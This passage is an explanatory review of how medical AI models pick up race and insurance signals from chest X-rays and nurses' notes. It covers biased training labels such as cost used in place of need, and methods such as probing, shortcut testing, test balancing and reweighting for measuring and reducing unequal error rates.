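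A team at Mount Sinai in New York reported an AUROC of 0.709 for predicting insurance status, according to AuntMinnie's *AI finds there's more on chest x-rays than meets the eye*. The study included patients of all ages, so Medicare's age limit could again explain much of the result. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem by including only patients under 65. They also kept only X-rays that were labelled "no finding" and showed no medical devices, which left 36,255 images from Boston and 6,261 from Stanford. They trained networks to distinguish patients with private insurance from those with Medicaid or Medicare.

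The best of three networks reached 0.70 in Boston and 0.68 at Stanford. The other two scored between 0.61 and 0.67. When the researchers assigned insurance types to the Boston images at random, all three networks fell to about 0.5, as expected. A model that used only age, sex and race reached 0.59, so those characteristics do not seem to explain the whole signal. However, Chen and colleagues grouped ages into three broad bands, and a network may estimate age more finely.

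Race was not the main source of the insurance signal either. Networks trained only on White patients' X-rays could not have learned to use race as a clue to insurance, but the best one reached 0.70 in Boston and 0.65 at Stanford. The drop at Stanford may be due to the small training set of about 2,500 images.

The signal could come from the body or from how staff took the X-ray. Chen and colleagues suggest that stress, nutrition and access to care may affect bone density, blood vessels and soft tissue. They argue that equipment does not fully explain the signal, because the strongest result came from a single hospital. But the Boston data contained nearly six times as many images, at a higher resolution, so a stronger result there is unsurprising whatever the cause. A single hospital also has many machines, and the study mixed front-to-back and back-to-front views. If publicly insured patients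 had their X-rays in the emergency department more often, the networks could have recognised that department's equipment.

Patients labeled "No finding" can still be ill. Americans under 65 generally qualify for Medicare only if they have a long-term disability or kidney failure, so some of the publicly insured patients probably had illnesses that the X-ray labels do not cover, though their X-rays could still show the effects. A model that predicts death or hospital admission could reasonably use these signs of illness, but it should not use the emergency department's equipment as a substitute for them.

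### How much of the racial signal could insurance explain?

Insurance type is a weak clue to race. In the Boston training data, 43.5% of White patients and 27.1% of Black patients had private insurance. Knowing every patient's insurance type would therefore distinguish the two groups with an AUROC of:

0.5 + (0.435 − 0.271)/2 ≈ 0.58

A network can only guess the insurance type. If its score has an AUROC of 0.70 for insurance and contains no other information about race, its AUROC for distinguishing White from Black patients is:

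0.5 + (0.70 − 0.5) × (0.435 − 0.271) ≈ 0.53

At Stanford, where the gap in private insurance was twice as large (57.8% of White patients and 24.6% of Black patients), the same calculation gives 0.56. Networks have recognised Black patients from chest X-rays with AUROCs of up to 0.99, so insurance can account for very little of their performance. But insurance type doesn't capture many of the differences between people's lives. Two people with private insurance may have grown up in very different housing, and a network might detect the lasting effects.

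### What nurses write down

Written notes contain more direct evidence of unequal care than X-rays do, because they record what staff noticed and how they described it. *Write It Like You See It* (Adam, Yang and colleagues, 2022) analysed nurses' notes on 28,032 patients at a Boston hospital and 29,807 at one in New York, all recorded as Black or White. The researchers deleted words that directly identify race, such as "African-American" and "Caucasian". In the New York notes, they also removed area codes, neighbourhoods and hospital names that could serve as proxies for race.

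Their best model still distinguished Black from White patients, with an AUROC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. It also did so among patients with the same condition, such as diabetes or obesity, and within individual hospital units. The table lists some of the most predictive words from the two hospitals.

| Kind of clue | Words that predicted Black race | Words that predicted White race |
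|---|---|---|
| Skin | "mongolian" (a kind of birthmark) | "reddened", "pale", "bruising" |
| Illness | "sickle", "asthma", "hypertension" | "hypothyroidism", "anxiety" |
| Personal life | "baptist", "bible" | "russian", "kosher", "husband" |

Some of these clues reflect real differences in health. Sickle cell disease is more common among Black Americans, and a model that predicts complications should account for it. Other clues, such as religious words in a note, are harmless in themselves but have no obvious relevance to diagnosis.

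The words about skin are more worrying. Nurses should record redness, paleness and bruising in every patient, and intensive care patients are at particular risk of skin damage because many cannot move. If nurses overlook redness on dark skin, their notes will lack an early sign of pressure sores, and a model trained on those notes cannot use it. Adam and colleagues note that their analysis cannot establish whether nurses missed these symptoms. An independent skin examination of the same patients would show whether they had.

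Differences in tone were smaller. In Boston, the phrase "very difficult" appeared in the notes of 4.9% of Black patients and 3.9% of White patients. In New York, "demanding" appeared in the notes of 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of White patients. But "difficult" often described a medical problem, such as veins that were hard to get a needle into, so counting the word alone would exaggerate how often nurses criticised patients.

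The Boston notes still predicted race with an AUROC of 0.73 after the researchers removed the 25 words most predictive of each race. The remaining words held many weak clues to race, as genetic variants do.

Doctors seemed unable to detect race from the same notes. Adam and colleagues showed ten of the Boston notes to 42 physicians, who identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time and described about three-quarters of their answers as complete guesses. The model would also have been right about half the time on these ten, because the researchers had deliberately chosen four notes that it classified correctly, four that it classified wrongly and two that it was unsure about. The survey therefore doesn't show that the model outperforms doctors, but it does suggest that doctors would struggle to spot the clues a model might be using.

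### Learning from unequal decisions

Racial clues in the notes become harmful if the label a model is trained to predict reflects unequal treatment. Adam and colleagues tested this with real notes and invented treatment decisions. They randomly assigned a condition that required treatment to half of a group of 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults, then made treatment less common among the Black patients with the condition. They trained a model to predict who received the treatment, using the notes and whether each patient had the condition, but not the patient's race.

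When Black patients were 10 percentage points less likely to receive the treatment in the training data, the model was 3 points less likely to recommend it for them. A gap of 30 points in the data produced a gap of nearly 10 points in the recommendations. The model reproduced only about a third of the bias, probably because it could infer race only imperfectly, and a model with clearer clues to race could reproduce more.

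The researchers knew which decisions were biased because they had invented them. In a real hospital, an analyst sees who received a painkiller but not who needed one, so checking the model against past prescriptions would hide the bias, as with the oximeter records. A better label would record each patient's need, measured the same way for everyone.

### Cost as a substitute for need

The best-known case of label bias comes from a commercial algorithm for selecting patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used the algorithm's scores, insurance claims and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The programme offered people with complex needs help from dedicated nurses and additional appointments. It automatically identified patients whose scores were at or above the 97th percentile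 and referred those at or above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

The algorithm used the previous year's claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs. It did not use race. Its label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year, on the assumption that people who need more care cost more.

By that standard, the algorithm worked equally well for both groups. Black patients at the median score went on to cost an average of $5,147, and White patients $4,995. Someone who checked only whether predicted costs matched actual costs would have found little sign of racial bias.

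Obermeyer and colleagues found that at the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure than White patients with the same score. Their diabetes was worse, with HbA1c about 0.6 percentage points higher. Since the G6PD variant lowers HbA1c in some Black patients, the true difference in blood sugar may have been larger.

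The discrepancy arose because the health system spent less on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, it spent an average of $1,801 less per year on Black patients. The gap was $1,144 among patients with the same specific illnesses, so differences in the kind of illness explain only part of it.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each chronic illness leads to $5,000 of spending a year for a White patient and $4,000 for a Black patient, and that the programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost of at least $19,000. Even if the algorithm predicted everyone's costs perfectly, Black patients would need an average of about 4.8 illnesses to qualify, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

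Lower spending reflects both access to care and what happens once a patient sees a doctor. All the patients had insurance, but poverty can still make it hard to get time off work, childcare or transport. Black patients averaged 4.3 outpatient visits a year, compared with 4.9 for White patients, despite having more illnesses. They made almost twice as many emergency visits. Mistrust and discrimination may also play a part. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. Their own data cannot separate these causes.

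### Changing the label

The researchers estimated how many Black patients the algorithm had overlooked by replacing White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it. They stopped when the next patients to be swapped were equally ill. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which no algorithm could know in advance, so it measures the size of the bias, not what a new algorithm would achieve.

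They tested a remedy by training three new models on the same kind of data, again without race, but each with a different label. The first predicted total costs, the second predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic illnesses would flare up. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses |
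|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total costs to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The patients selected by illness accounted for a smaller share of total costs but almost the same share of avoidable costs, which better-coordinated care is most likely to reduce. Selecting sicker patients would therefore have given up little of the programme's potential savings.

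Doctors had corrected only a small part of the bias. Among patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If doctors had enrolled the same proportion of people at each level of the score but chosen them at random, the share would have been 18.3%. If they had instead chosen those with the most predicted illnesses at each level, it would have been 26.9%.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The algorithm had never used race as an input, so removing race could not have achieved this reduction.

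Illness counts are also an imperfect label because they leave out undiagnosed illness. A race term can sometimes offset such gaps, but a direct measurement of health, such as blood pressure taken the same way for everyone, would address the cause.

### Knee pain that the standard grade missed

In the cost algorithm, the biased label came from spending. A doctor's reading of an image can also be a poor label, even if the doctor follows the standard rules. Radiologists commonly grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, based on features such as bony growths and narrowing of the joint. Black patients report more pain than White patients with the same grade. Their additional pain may come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or the grade may not reflect painful damage inside it.

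In *An Algorithmic Approach to Reducing Unexplained Pain Disparities in Underserved Populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) tested the second explanation by changing the label. They trained a neural network to predict the pain patients reported in each knee from its X-ray. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, the data came from a long-running American study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. The team used 25,049 observations of 2,877 people for training and 11,320 observations of another 1,295 for validation. The network also learned to predict 19 features that radiologists had graded.

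The researchers then measured the average difference in pain between racial groups after adjusting for severity. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade removed 9% of the gap (95% confidence interval 3% to 16%), while adjusting for the network's prediction removed 43%.

This suggests that the X-rays contain signs of painful damage that the standard grade misses. This can affect treatment, because doctors consider the severity of arthritis when they decide whether to offer a knee replacement. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, argues that the grade's shortcomings disproportionately affect how doctors treat pain in minority and low-income patients.

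A network that only recognised race and predicted more pain for Black patients would not have reduced the gap. Among patients of the same race, its predictions would have been unrelated to pain, so the statistical adjustment would have given them almost no weight. But a network could detect some real damage and also add a few points for every Black patient. If it added 4.3 points and its predictions otherwise tracked pain equally well within each group, it would appear to explain 43% of a 10-point gap without finding any additional damage in Black patients' knees. Training a network on patients of only one race would prevent it from learning to add these points.

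Reported pain is also an imperfect label because unequal care can affect it. Patients who cannot get effective painkillers or physiotherapy may report more pain from the same damage. More than half of the gap remained after the adjustment, so causes outside the knee may contribute to it.

Still, a feature can correlate with race because it shows disease that doctors overlook. Suppose a type of joint damage is twice as common among Black patients and does not count towards the standard grade. Forcing the network to ignore everything correlated with race could remove its ability to detect that damage. Its scores would look more equal between the groups, but Black patients' pain would again seem to have no cause in the knee.

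## Whether a diagnostic model uses the race information it encodes

A network trained to diagnose disease can encode information about race in its internal features without using that information for any prediction. The concern that chest X-ray networks do use it comes from findings that networks can recognise race from X-rays and that diagnostic networks make different errors in different racial groups.

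### Underdiagnosis in chest X-ray models

The best-known evidence of unequal errors comes from *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021). Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on three public collections totaling 707,626 X-rays and studied the label "no finding", which means that an X-ray shows none of the listed diseases. Their underdiagnosis rate is the share of patients with a recorded disease whose X-rays the network labels "no finding", which is the false positive rate for that label. If a hospital used such a network to decide whom to see first, these patients would wait longer.

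Only the Boston collection included patients' race. In that collection, Black and Hispanic patients had higher underdiagnosis rates than White patients. Rates were also high for women, people under 20 and people with Medicaid. Hispanic women had higher rates than White women.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the networks called sick patients healthy more often in some groups, and called healthy patients sick less often in those same groups. More random errors would have raised both rates, so the researchers concluded that the networks selectively underdiagnosed these groups.

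The networks had received only images. Gichoya and colleagues had meanwhile recovered race from the features of a diagnostic network. Together, the findings suggest that a network might detect that a patient is Black and lower its estimate of disease as a result. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warned that networks' ability to detect race could harm patients, but they did not test whether it caused the unequal errors.

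### What a probe can show

To probe a diagnostic network for race, researchers freeze it and replace its final layer, which turns features into diagnoses, with one that predicts race. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) explain the probe's limits in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, using the example of a network that sorts symbols by colour (blue or orange) and a probe that predicts their shape (cross or circle). There are three possibilities.

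- Colour depends on one feature and shape on another. A network trained on colour needs only the colour feature, so a probe for shape fails.
- Colour and shape depend on the same two features, combined differently. Colour might depend on their sum and shape on their difference. The probe can identify shape perfectly, although shape is irrelevant to colour.
- Colour and shape go together, so that nearly all the crosses are blue. The probe succeeds, and the network may be using shape to predict colour.

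A probe for race must succeed if the network uses race, but it can also succeed, even perfectly, if the network doesn't. A high score is therefore no better evidence than a moderate one that the network uses race.

Glocker and colleagues then used Stanford chest X-rays to probe four networks for race information. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each racial group from the other two.

| What the network had learned before the probe | Asian | Black | White |
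|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, from all patients' X-rays | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Disease, from White patients' X-rays only | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Objects in everyday photographs | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The network trained on photographs was not trained on X-rays, but a probe could recover race just as well from its features as from those of the diagnostic networks. Even random calculations on the pixels preserved some information about race. Training on disease therefore did not noticeably increase the race information that a probe could recover.

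### Balancing the test patients

Unequal error rates may also reflect differences between the patients in each group, such as age. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, report that in the Stanford data, 7% of X-rays from White women over 40 and 9% of those from Black women over 40 are labelled "no finding". Among women under 40, the figures are 15% and 21%. A network that can estimate age from an X-ray will tend to give younger people higher "no finding" scores, and so will classify more of the sick ones as healthy. Black patients in the Stanford data are 5–8 years younger on average than the other groups.

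Glocker and colleagues tested this explanation by resampling X-rays from the original test patients to build a new test set in which the racial groups were the same size and had similar ages and rates of disease. They did not change the network. The table shows false positive rates at a threshold chosen to make the overall rate 20%.

| Label and hospital | White, original | Black, original | White, balanced | Black, balanced |
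|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No finding", Stanford | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| "No finding", Boston | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| Pleural effusion, Stanford | 21% | 16% | 21% | 18% |
| Pleural effusion, Boston | 22% | 15% | 22% | 16% |

For "no finding", the gap in false positive rates disappeared at Stanford and shrank from 6 points to 1 in Boston. The change probably came from balancing age and the mix of diseases. Changing only the number of sick and healthy people could not have caused it, because the false positive rate includes only people without the label.

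Most of the gap for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) remained. The false positive rate was low, but the networks also missed more effusions in Black patients than in White patients. In the balanced Stanford set, the network detected 72% of effusions in Black patients and 78% in White patients, with AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.87. In Boston, the AUROC was slightly higher for Black patients, so that network ranked their X-rays at least as well as those of White patients but gave them lower scores.

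The team also tested each hospital's network on the other hospital's patients. The gaps stayed much the same, although the two networks were trained on quite different populations. This suggests that the gaps come from the test patients rather than from associations found in only one training set. But both networks could have learned an association present in both collections, such as the lower rate of effusion among Black patients.

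### Training one network on disease and race together

Glocker and colleagues next trained a single network to predict disease, sex and race at the same time. They expected it to use overlapping features for race and disease if race helped to predict disease. Sex dominated the first main direction in which the network's features varied, disease the second, and race the third and fourth. Diagnostic accuracy hardly changed, with an AUROC for effusion of 0.86 at Stanford and 0.90 in Boston.

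This resembles the second colour-and-shape case, in which the network encodes both characteristics but can predict one without using the other. The researchers found no strong evidence that the diagnostic networks used race. However, they noted that their plots could miss weak relationships. In statistical tests, effusion scores also differed between Black patients and the other groups.

The error rates of the jointly trained network suggest that race may matter more than this. In Boston, the ordinary network detected 84% of effusions in White patients and 79% in Black patients. The jointly trained network detected 86% and 74%. Its false positive rate was lower for Black patients, at 11% compared with 15%, and slightly higher for White patients, at 23% compared with 22%.

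A rough calculation shows how closely this matches the use of race as a clue. In the Boston training data, effusion appears in 27% of White patients' X-rays and 16% of Black patients'. Suppose that scores follow bell curves and that a network knows every patient's race. If it adjusts its scores by exactly as much as those prevalences warrant, Black patients' scores will be about 0.4 standard deviations lower than White patients'. The error rates imply a gap of about 0.2 for the ordinary network and nearly 0.5 for the jointly trained one. At Stanford, where the prevalences are closer, full use of race would produce a gap of 0.23, and joint training raised the implied gap from 0.19 to 0.24.

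These figures come from one training run of each kind at each hospital, and the researchers did not balance the test sets, so other differences between patients contribute to the figures. Still, they suggest that a network may use race more when race is easier to read from its features. Testing this properly requires many networks that encode race to different degrees.

### Shortcut testing

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) test whether a diagnostic network uses a characteristic such as age as a shortcut. They add a second output that predicts age and multiply its influence on the shared features by a number they choose. A positive number makes the features encode age more strongly, and a negative number makes them encode it less. They train five networks at each of 25 settings, for a total of 125. They then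 measure how well a probe can predict age from each network and how much the network's error rates vary with age. If error rates consistently vary more with age in the networks that encode age more strongly, they conclude that age acts as a shortcut.

To check the method, they changed the link between age and effusion in the training data. In one version, they removed X-rays until patients with effusion were about 11 years older on average than those without it. In another, they matched the two groups' ages. They also tested a network that recognises acne in skin photographs and one that detects enlarged hearts in Stanford X-rays of Black and White patients.

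| Diagnosis and characteristic | Correlation between encoding and unfairness |
|---|---|
| Effusion and age, original data | 0.22 |
| Effusion and age, strengthened link | 0.67 |
| Effusion and age, matched ages | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Acne and age | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Enlarged heart and race | 0.47 |

The test detected the shortcut that the researchers had strengthened and found none when ages were matched in the training data. The amount of age information a network encoded would have been a poor guide to whether it used the shortcut. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, error rates changed with each decade of patient age by an average of 1.6% after training on matched data and 47% after training on data with the strengthened link.

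The result for enlarged hearts is direct evidence that encoding race can make a diagnostic network less fair, because some networks that encoded race less were fairer than the original and equally accurate. Brown and colleagues treated any effect of race on this diagnosis as a shortcut, but accepted that age might also have a legitimate effect, since the risk of many diseases rises with age.

The acne network was much worse at recognising acne in older patients, but the researchers found no clear sign that encoding age was responsible. They suggest that acne may look different in older people or be labelled less accurately. However, the network's correlation of 0.18 is close to the 0.22 that they counted as a shortcut for effusion, so there is little evidence against a weak shortcut.

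A correlation in this test measures how consistently fairness changes with encoding, not how large the change is, so a correlation of 0.47 could accompany a small change in error rates. The test can also mislead if the settings barely change the encoding or if one group has too few patients for reliable error rates.

### Corrections that fail at new hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined the same relationship on a larger scale in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 networks on the Boston X-rays, using four diagnostic labels, four ways of grouping patients, six training methods and many settings. They measured encoding with a probe, and fairness by the gap between groups in the share of sick patients the network missed. For the "no finding" label, that share is the false positive rate.

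Networks that encoded more about a characteristic generally had larger gaps. The correlation between encoding and gap size was 0.71 for race in predicting effusion, 0.82 for age in predicting "no finding", and 0.59 for sex in predicting pneumothorax (air around the lungs). The researchers concluded that diagnostic networks use demographic shortcuts.

A correlation of 0.71 means that encoding statistically accounts for about half of the variation in the gaps. But these networks differed in general training settings, such as how quickly they learned, which could affect both encoding and fairness. Brown and colleagues changed the encoding directly, which gives stronger evidence of cause and effect, although they tested race with only one diagnosis.

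Training methods that rebalance the data or remove demographic information narrowed the gaps in Boston with little loss of AUROC. However, for "no finding", networks with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger differences between groups in how well their scores matched the actual frequency of the label.

Some conflict of this kind is unavoidable when prevalence differs, because equal error rates make a positive result more reliable in the group where the disease is more common. Suppose a network detects 80% of cases in two groups, with a false positive rate of 20% in both. If 30% of one group and 10% of the other have the disease, 63% of positive results will be correct in the first group and 31% in the second.

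The improvements in fairness often did not carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested the Boston networks on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but across 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient group, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was negative in five and only weakly positive in three. For pneumothorax with patients grouped by sex and race, it was −0.50, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

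A model can develop a gap between groups at a new hospital because the change of hospital affects one group more than another. A network trained at Stanford misclassified sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate. When the researchers applied it in Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

Yang and colleagues found that when developers have data from only one hospital, choosing the network that encodes the least demographic information leads to smaller gaps at other hospitals, on average, than choosing the network with the smallest gap at the first hospital. This fits the idea that networks use demographic information as a shortcut, because an association between a characteristic and disease in Boston may be weaker or reversed elsewhere. However, only one of the outside collections recorded race, so most of the evidence from new hospitals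 concerns age and sex.

### Foundation models

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a network already trained on a very large dataset, and adapt it to their own task. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022) studied one whose training included more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. They used a test set balanced for race, age and disease to compare it with an ordinary diagnostic network trained at Stanford.

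The researchers looked at the three directions in which each network's features varied most, and these mostly captured disease. Along these directions, they made 12 comparisons between men and women or between racial groups. Ten showed significant differences in the foundation model, compared with four in the ordinary network.

Diagnostic models built on the foundation model also performed worse overall. Their performance on effusion was 10.7–11.6% lower for Black patients than their average across groups. The measure was the detection rate minus the false positive rate, so a model that raised both rates equally would not score better.

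"Dataset size alone does not guarantee a better or fairer model," Glocker said in the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023). But the comparison was somewhat uneven. The foundation model's owners did not release its weights, so the team could train only new layers on top of its frozen features, while all the ordinary network's layers had been adapted to the Stanford X-rays.

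Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, which learned by matching X-rays to radiologists' reports, without disease labels. Reports can contain the same omissions as labels, so this training may not avoid the labels' biases. A probe identified Black patients from CheXzero's features with an AUROC of 0.78.

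Three radiologists with more than ten years' experience in chest imaging also tried to identify race from the same 480 X-rays and did only slightly better than chance. This supports the belief that Gichoya and colleagues described among radiologists but did not test.

On 666 Stanford X-rays, CheXzero was about as accurate as radiologists, but its rates of missed disease differed more between groups than theirs did. The comparison by race rests on few patients. If Black patients made up the same share of this set as of the whole Stanford collection, they contributed only about 36 X-rays, and fewer for any one disease. The researchers also averaged the results of three radiologists, which reduces some of the chance variation that remains in a single model's results.

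Learning from reports rather than labels did not make the model consistently more or less fair. In Boston, CheXzero had smaller gaps than a conventional network of similar accuracy, but it generally had larger ones at other hospitals. Adding a patient's sex, age or race to the text prompt narrowed the gaps for some labels, such as "no finding", but not for pneumonia.

### Equal rankings and unequal error rates

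The effusion results from Boston suggest that a network can rank patients equally well in two racial groups and still have different error rates. Lotfinia and colleagues tested how common this is by combining nine public image networks with 13 chest X-ray findings. Each of the 117 models is a simple classifier on a network's frozen features. It uses one threshold for all patients, set to detect 80% of cases in a separate sample.

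| Comparison of racial groups | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant difference in AUROC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Median gap in AUROC | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Median gap expected by chance | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| Models with a significant difference in false positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median gap in false positive rate | 12 points | 6 points |
| Median gap expected by chance | 4 points | 3 points |

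Each gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group values, so even identical groups would show some gap by chance. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled all the patients, the difference in AUROC was significant in 40 models, but this again mixes differences between hospitals with differences between racial groups.

As in the electrocardiogram example, a shift in one group's scores can leave the AUROC unchanged but alter both error rates. Suppose healthy people's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in group A and on 0.3 in group B. A shared threshold of 0.84 gives false positive rates of about 20% in A and 29% in B. If sick people in B also score 0.3 higher than those in A, the AUROC is the same in both groups, and a threshold of 1.14 for B would give both groups the same error rates.

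The 117 models mostly followed this pattern. In Boston, the racial group with the lowest false positive rate also had the lowest detection rate in 60 models, compared with about 29 expected by chance. Among Boston patients under 40, Hispanic patients had a median false positive rate of 13% and a median detection rate of 50%, compared with 28% and 70% for White patients. Under the bell-curve assumption, the difference in each rate corresponds to a shift of about half a standard deviation.

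A shift would also produce the inverse relationship that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found between the two kinds of error. This relationship rules out purely random errors, as they argued, but does not show that the model is worse at separating sick from healthy people in the affected groups.

The AUROC result is weaker than "none of 117" suggests. The models share the same patients, so they are not 117 independent tests. To check the method, the researchers randomly reassigned race among patients and added noise to the smallest group's scores. Their test detected the resulting gap only 64% of the time when the median AUROC gap was 0.078, and 25% of the time when it was 0.042. The test could therefore easily have missed real differences of a few hundredths.

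The same check gives reason to be cautious about small gaps in other studies. A patient may have many X-rays, and a statistical test that treats each one as a separate person overstates the evidence. When the researchers randomly reassigned race, such a test produced a significant gap in false positive rates 52% of the time, compared with 5% when they resampled whole patients.

### Two explanations for the shift

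One explanation is that the patients differ. A group may be younger, have milder disease or have more X-rays from portable machines, and any of these can change the group's scores. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* favours this explanation, describing racial shortcuts in diagnostic networks as minor, if they exist at all, and noting that gaps tend to disappear after adjustment for age, sex and disease.

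The other explanation is that the model uses race. If it lowers every Black patient's score by the same amount because the disease is less common among Black patients in the training data, the AUROC for Black patients stays the same, while their detection and false positive rates both fall. A simple racial shortcut would therefore produce equal AUROCs, so Lotfinia and colleagues' results cannot exclude one.

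Lotfinia and colleagues' other experiments do not rule out the use of race information either. The median gap in false positive rates was 9 percentage points with both a randomly initialised network and the public networks, so the gap does not depend on what a network learned during its original training. But Glocker and colleagues' probes found race information even in random features, and the classifier that Lotfinia and colleagues trained on those features could have used it. Training the underlying networks on equal numbers of patients from each racial group did not reduce the gap, but the classifier still learned from the original, unbalanced data.

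Whether a model uses the race information it encodes probably varies with the diagnosis. For "no finding", balancing the patients removed nearly all of the gap, leaving little that the use of race could explain. For enlarged hearts, fairness changed when Brown and colleagues changed the model's encoding of race, and differences between patients cannot easily explain that change. The conclusion is less certain for effusion. The gap remained after balancing and grew when a network also learned to predict race, but severity and imaging conditions could still explain some of it.

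A hospital can correct a shift by changing the threshold, whatever caused the shift, and Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining thresholds before retraining a model. Lotter narrowed the gaps without using race by setting a separate threshold for each X-ray view. Setting a threshold for each patient group would be more direct, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object that the hospital would have to know each patient's group and would soon need too many thresholds. Four racial groups, two sexes, four age bands and three types of insurance would require 96 thresholds, many based on very few patients.

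### Errors that the labels share

All these comparisons are reliable only if the labels are about equally accurate in every group. Test labels usually come from the same collection as the training labels. As with the oximeter records, a biased model can appear fair when both sets contain the same errors. Bernhardt and colleagues add that biased labels can make a fair model appear biased.

Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients in a group have a disease, and radiologists miss it in 100 of them. Their reports therefore label 300 X-rays as diseased and 700 as "no finding". In another group of the same size, the reports are correct.

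A perfect network would identify all 400 sick patients in the first group. Judged by the labels, it would appear to overdiagnose 100 of the 700 patients labelled "no finding", or 14%, and to make no errors in the second group. A network that copied the reports exactly would appear perfect in both groups, even though it would miss a quarter of the sick patients in the first.

If the labels miss diagnoses in one group, an accurate network will therefore tend to look as if it overdiagnoses that group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found apparent underdiagnosis, so missed diagnoses in the labels are unlikely to explain their result. The true underdiagnosis could be worse than they measured, because they could not count patients whose disease was missing from the reports.

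The labels also contain other errors because software extracted them from written reports. In one comparison with radiologists' labels, the F1 score for "no finding", which reflects both missed and false labels and equals 1 for complete agreement, was as low as 0.76. Resampling cannot correct wrong labels. Shortcut testing measures fairness against the same labels, so it can miss a shortcut that reproduces their bias.

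Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that relabelling the images is the most effective remedy. Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero with radiologists on Stanford X-rays that specialists had labelled specifically for testing, so the results do not depend on the original reports. But new readings would still miss any sign of disease that radiologists generally overlook, as the standard grade did in the knee study. Giving every patient in a test group a CT scan, whatever their X-ray seemed to show, would provide labels that do not depend on anyone's reading of the X-ray.

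## Methods for separating race from the disease signal

Geneticists can hold ancestry constant by adding it to a regression, but an X-ray has no separate variable for race, because the clues are spread across the image and may overlap with signs of disease. Developers have therefore tried to weaken the link between race and diagnosis in the training data, the image, the network's internal features or its output. Each method depends on an assumption about why race and disease are linked in the data, and a wrong assumption can make the model worse.

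### Matching and reweighting the training data

If race does not predict the label in the training data, a network gains nothing by using it as a shortcut. Matching achieves this by keeping, for example, one sick White patient of similar age for every sick Black patient, doing the same for healthy patients, and discarding the rest. Reweighting keeps everyone but makes some patients count more than others. A patient in group a with label y gets the weight:

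weight = P(y) / P(y | a)

Here P(y) is the share of all patients with that label, and P(y | a) is the share within the patient's group.

In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 people, 30% of A and 10% of B have a disease. Each sick person gets a weight of 0.67 in A and 2 in B, and each healthy person gets a weight of 1.14 in A and 0.89 in B. Both groups now count as 200 sick and 800 healthy people, so recognising a person's group no longer helps to predict the disease. But the 100 sick people in B now count as 200, so anything unusual about them also counts double.

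Reweighting also changes what the scores mean. Suppose an X-ray shows a pattern that is four times as common in sick people as in healthy people. A network trained on the reweighted data would estimate a 50% risk for a patient in either group. At the original prevalences, the correct risks are 63% in A and 31% in B, so its estimates are wrong for both groups unless the difference in prevalence disappears where doctors use the network.

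Real networks show a similar conflict. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the study of 3,456 networks, reports a correlation of −0.64 between the racial gap in error rates and the racial gap in calibration for "no finding", so when one gap was smaller, the other tended to be larger. Some training methods closed a gap of about 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults in how often the networks missed enlarged hearts, but such improvements often failed to carry over to new hospitals.

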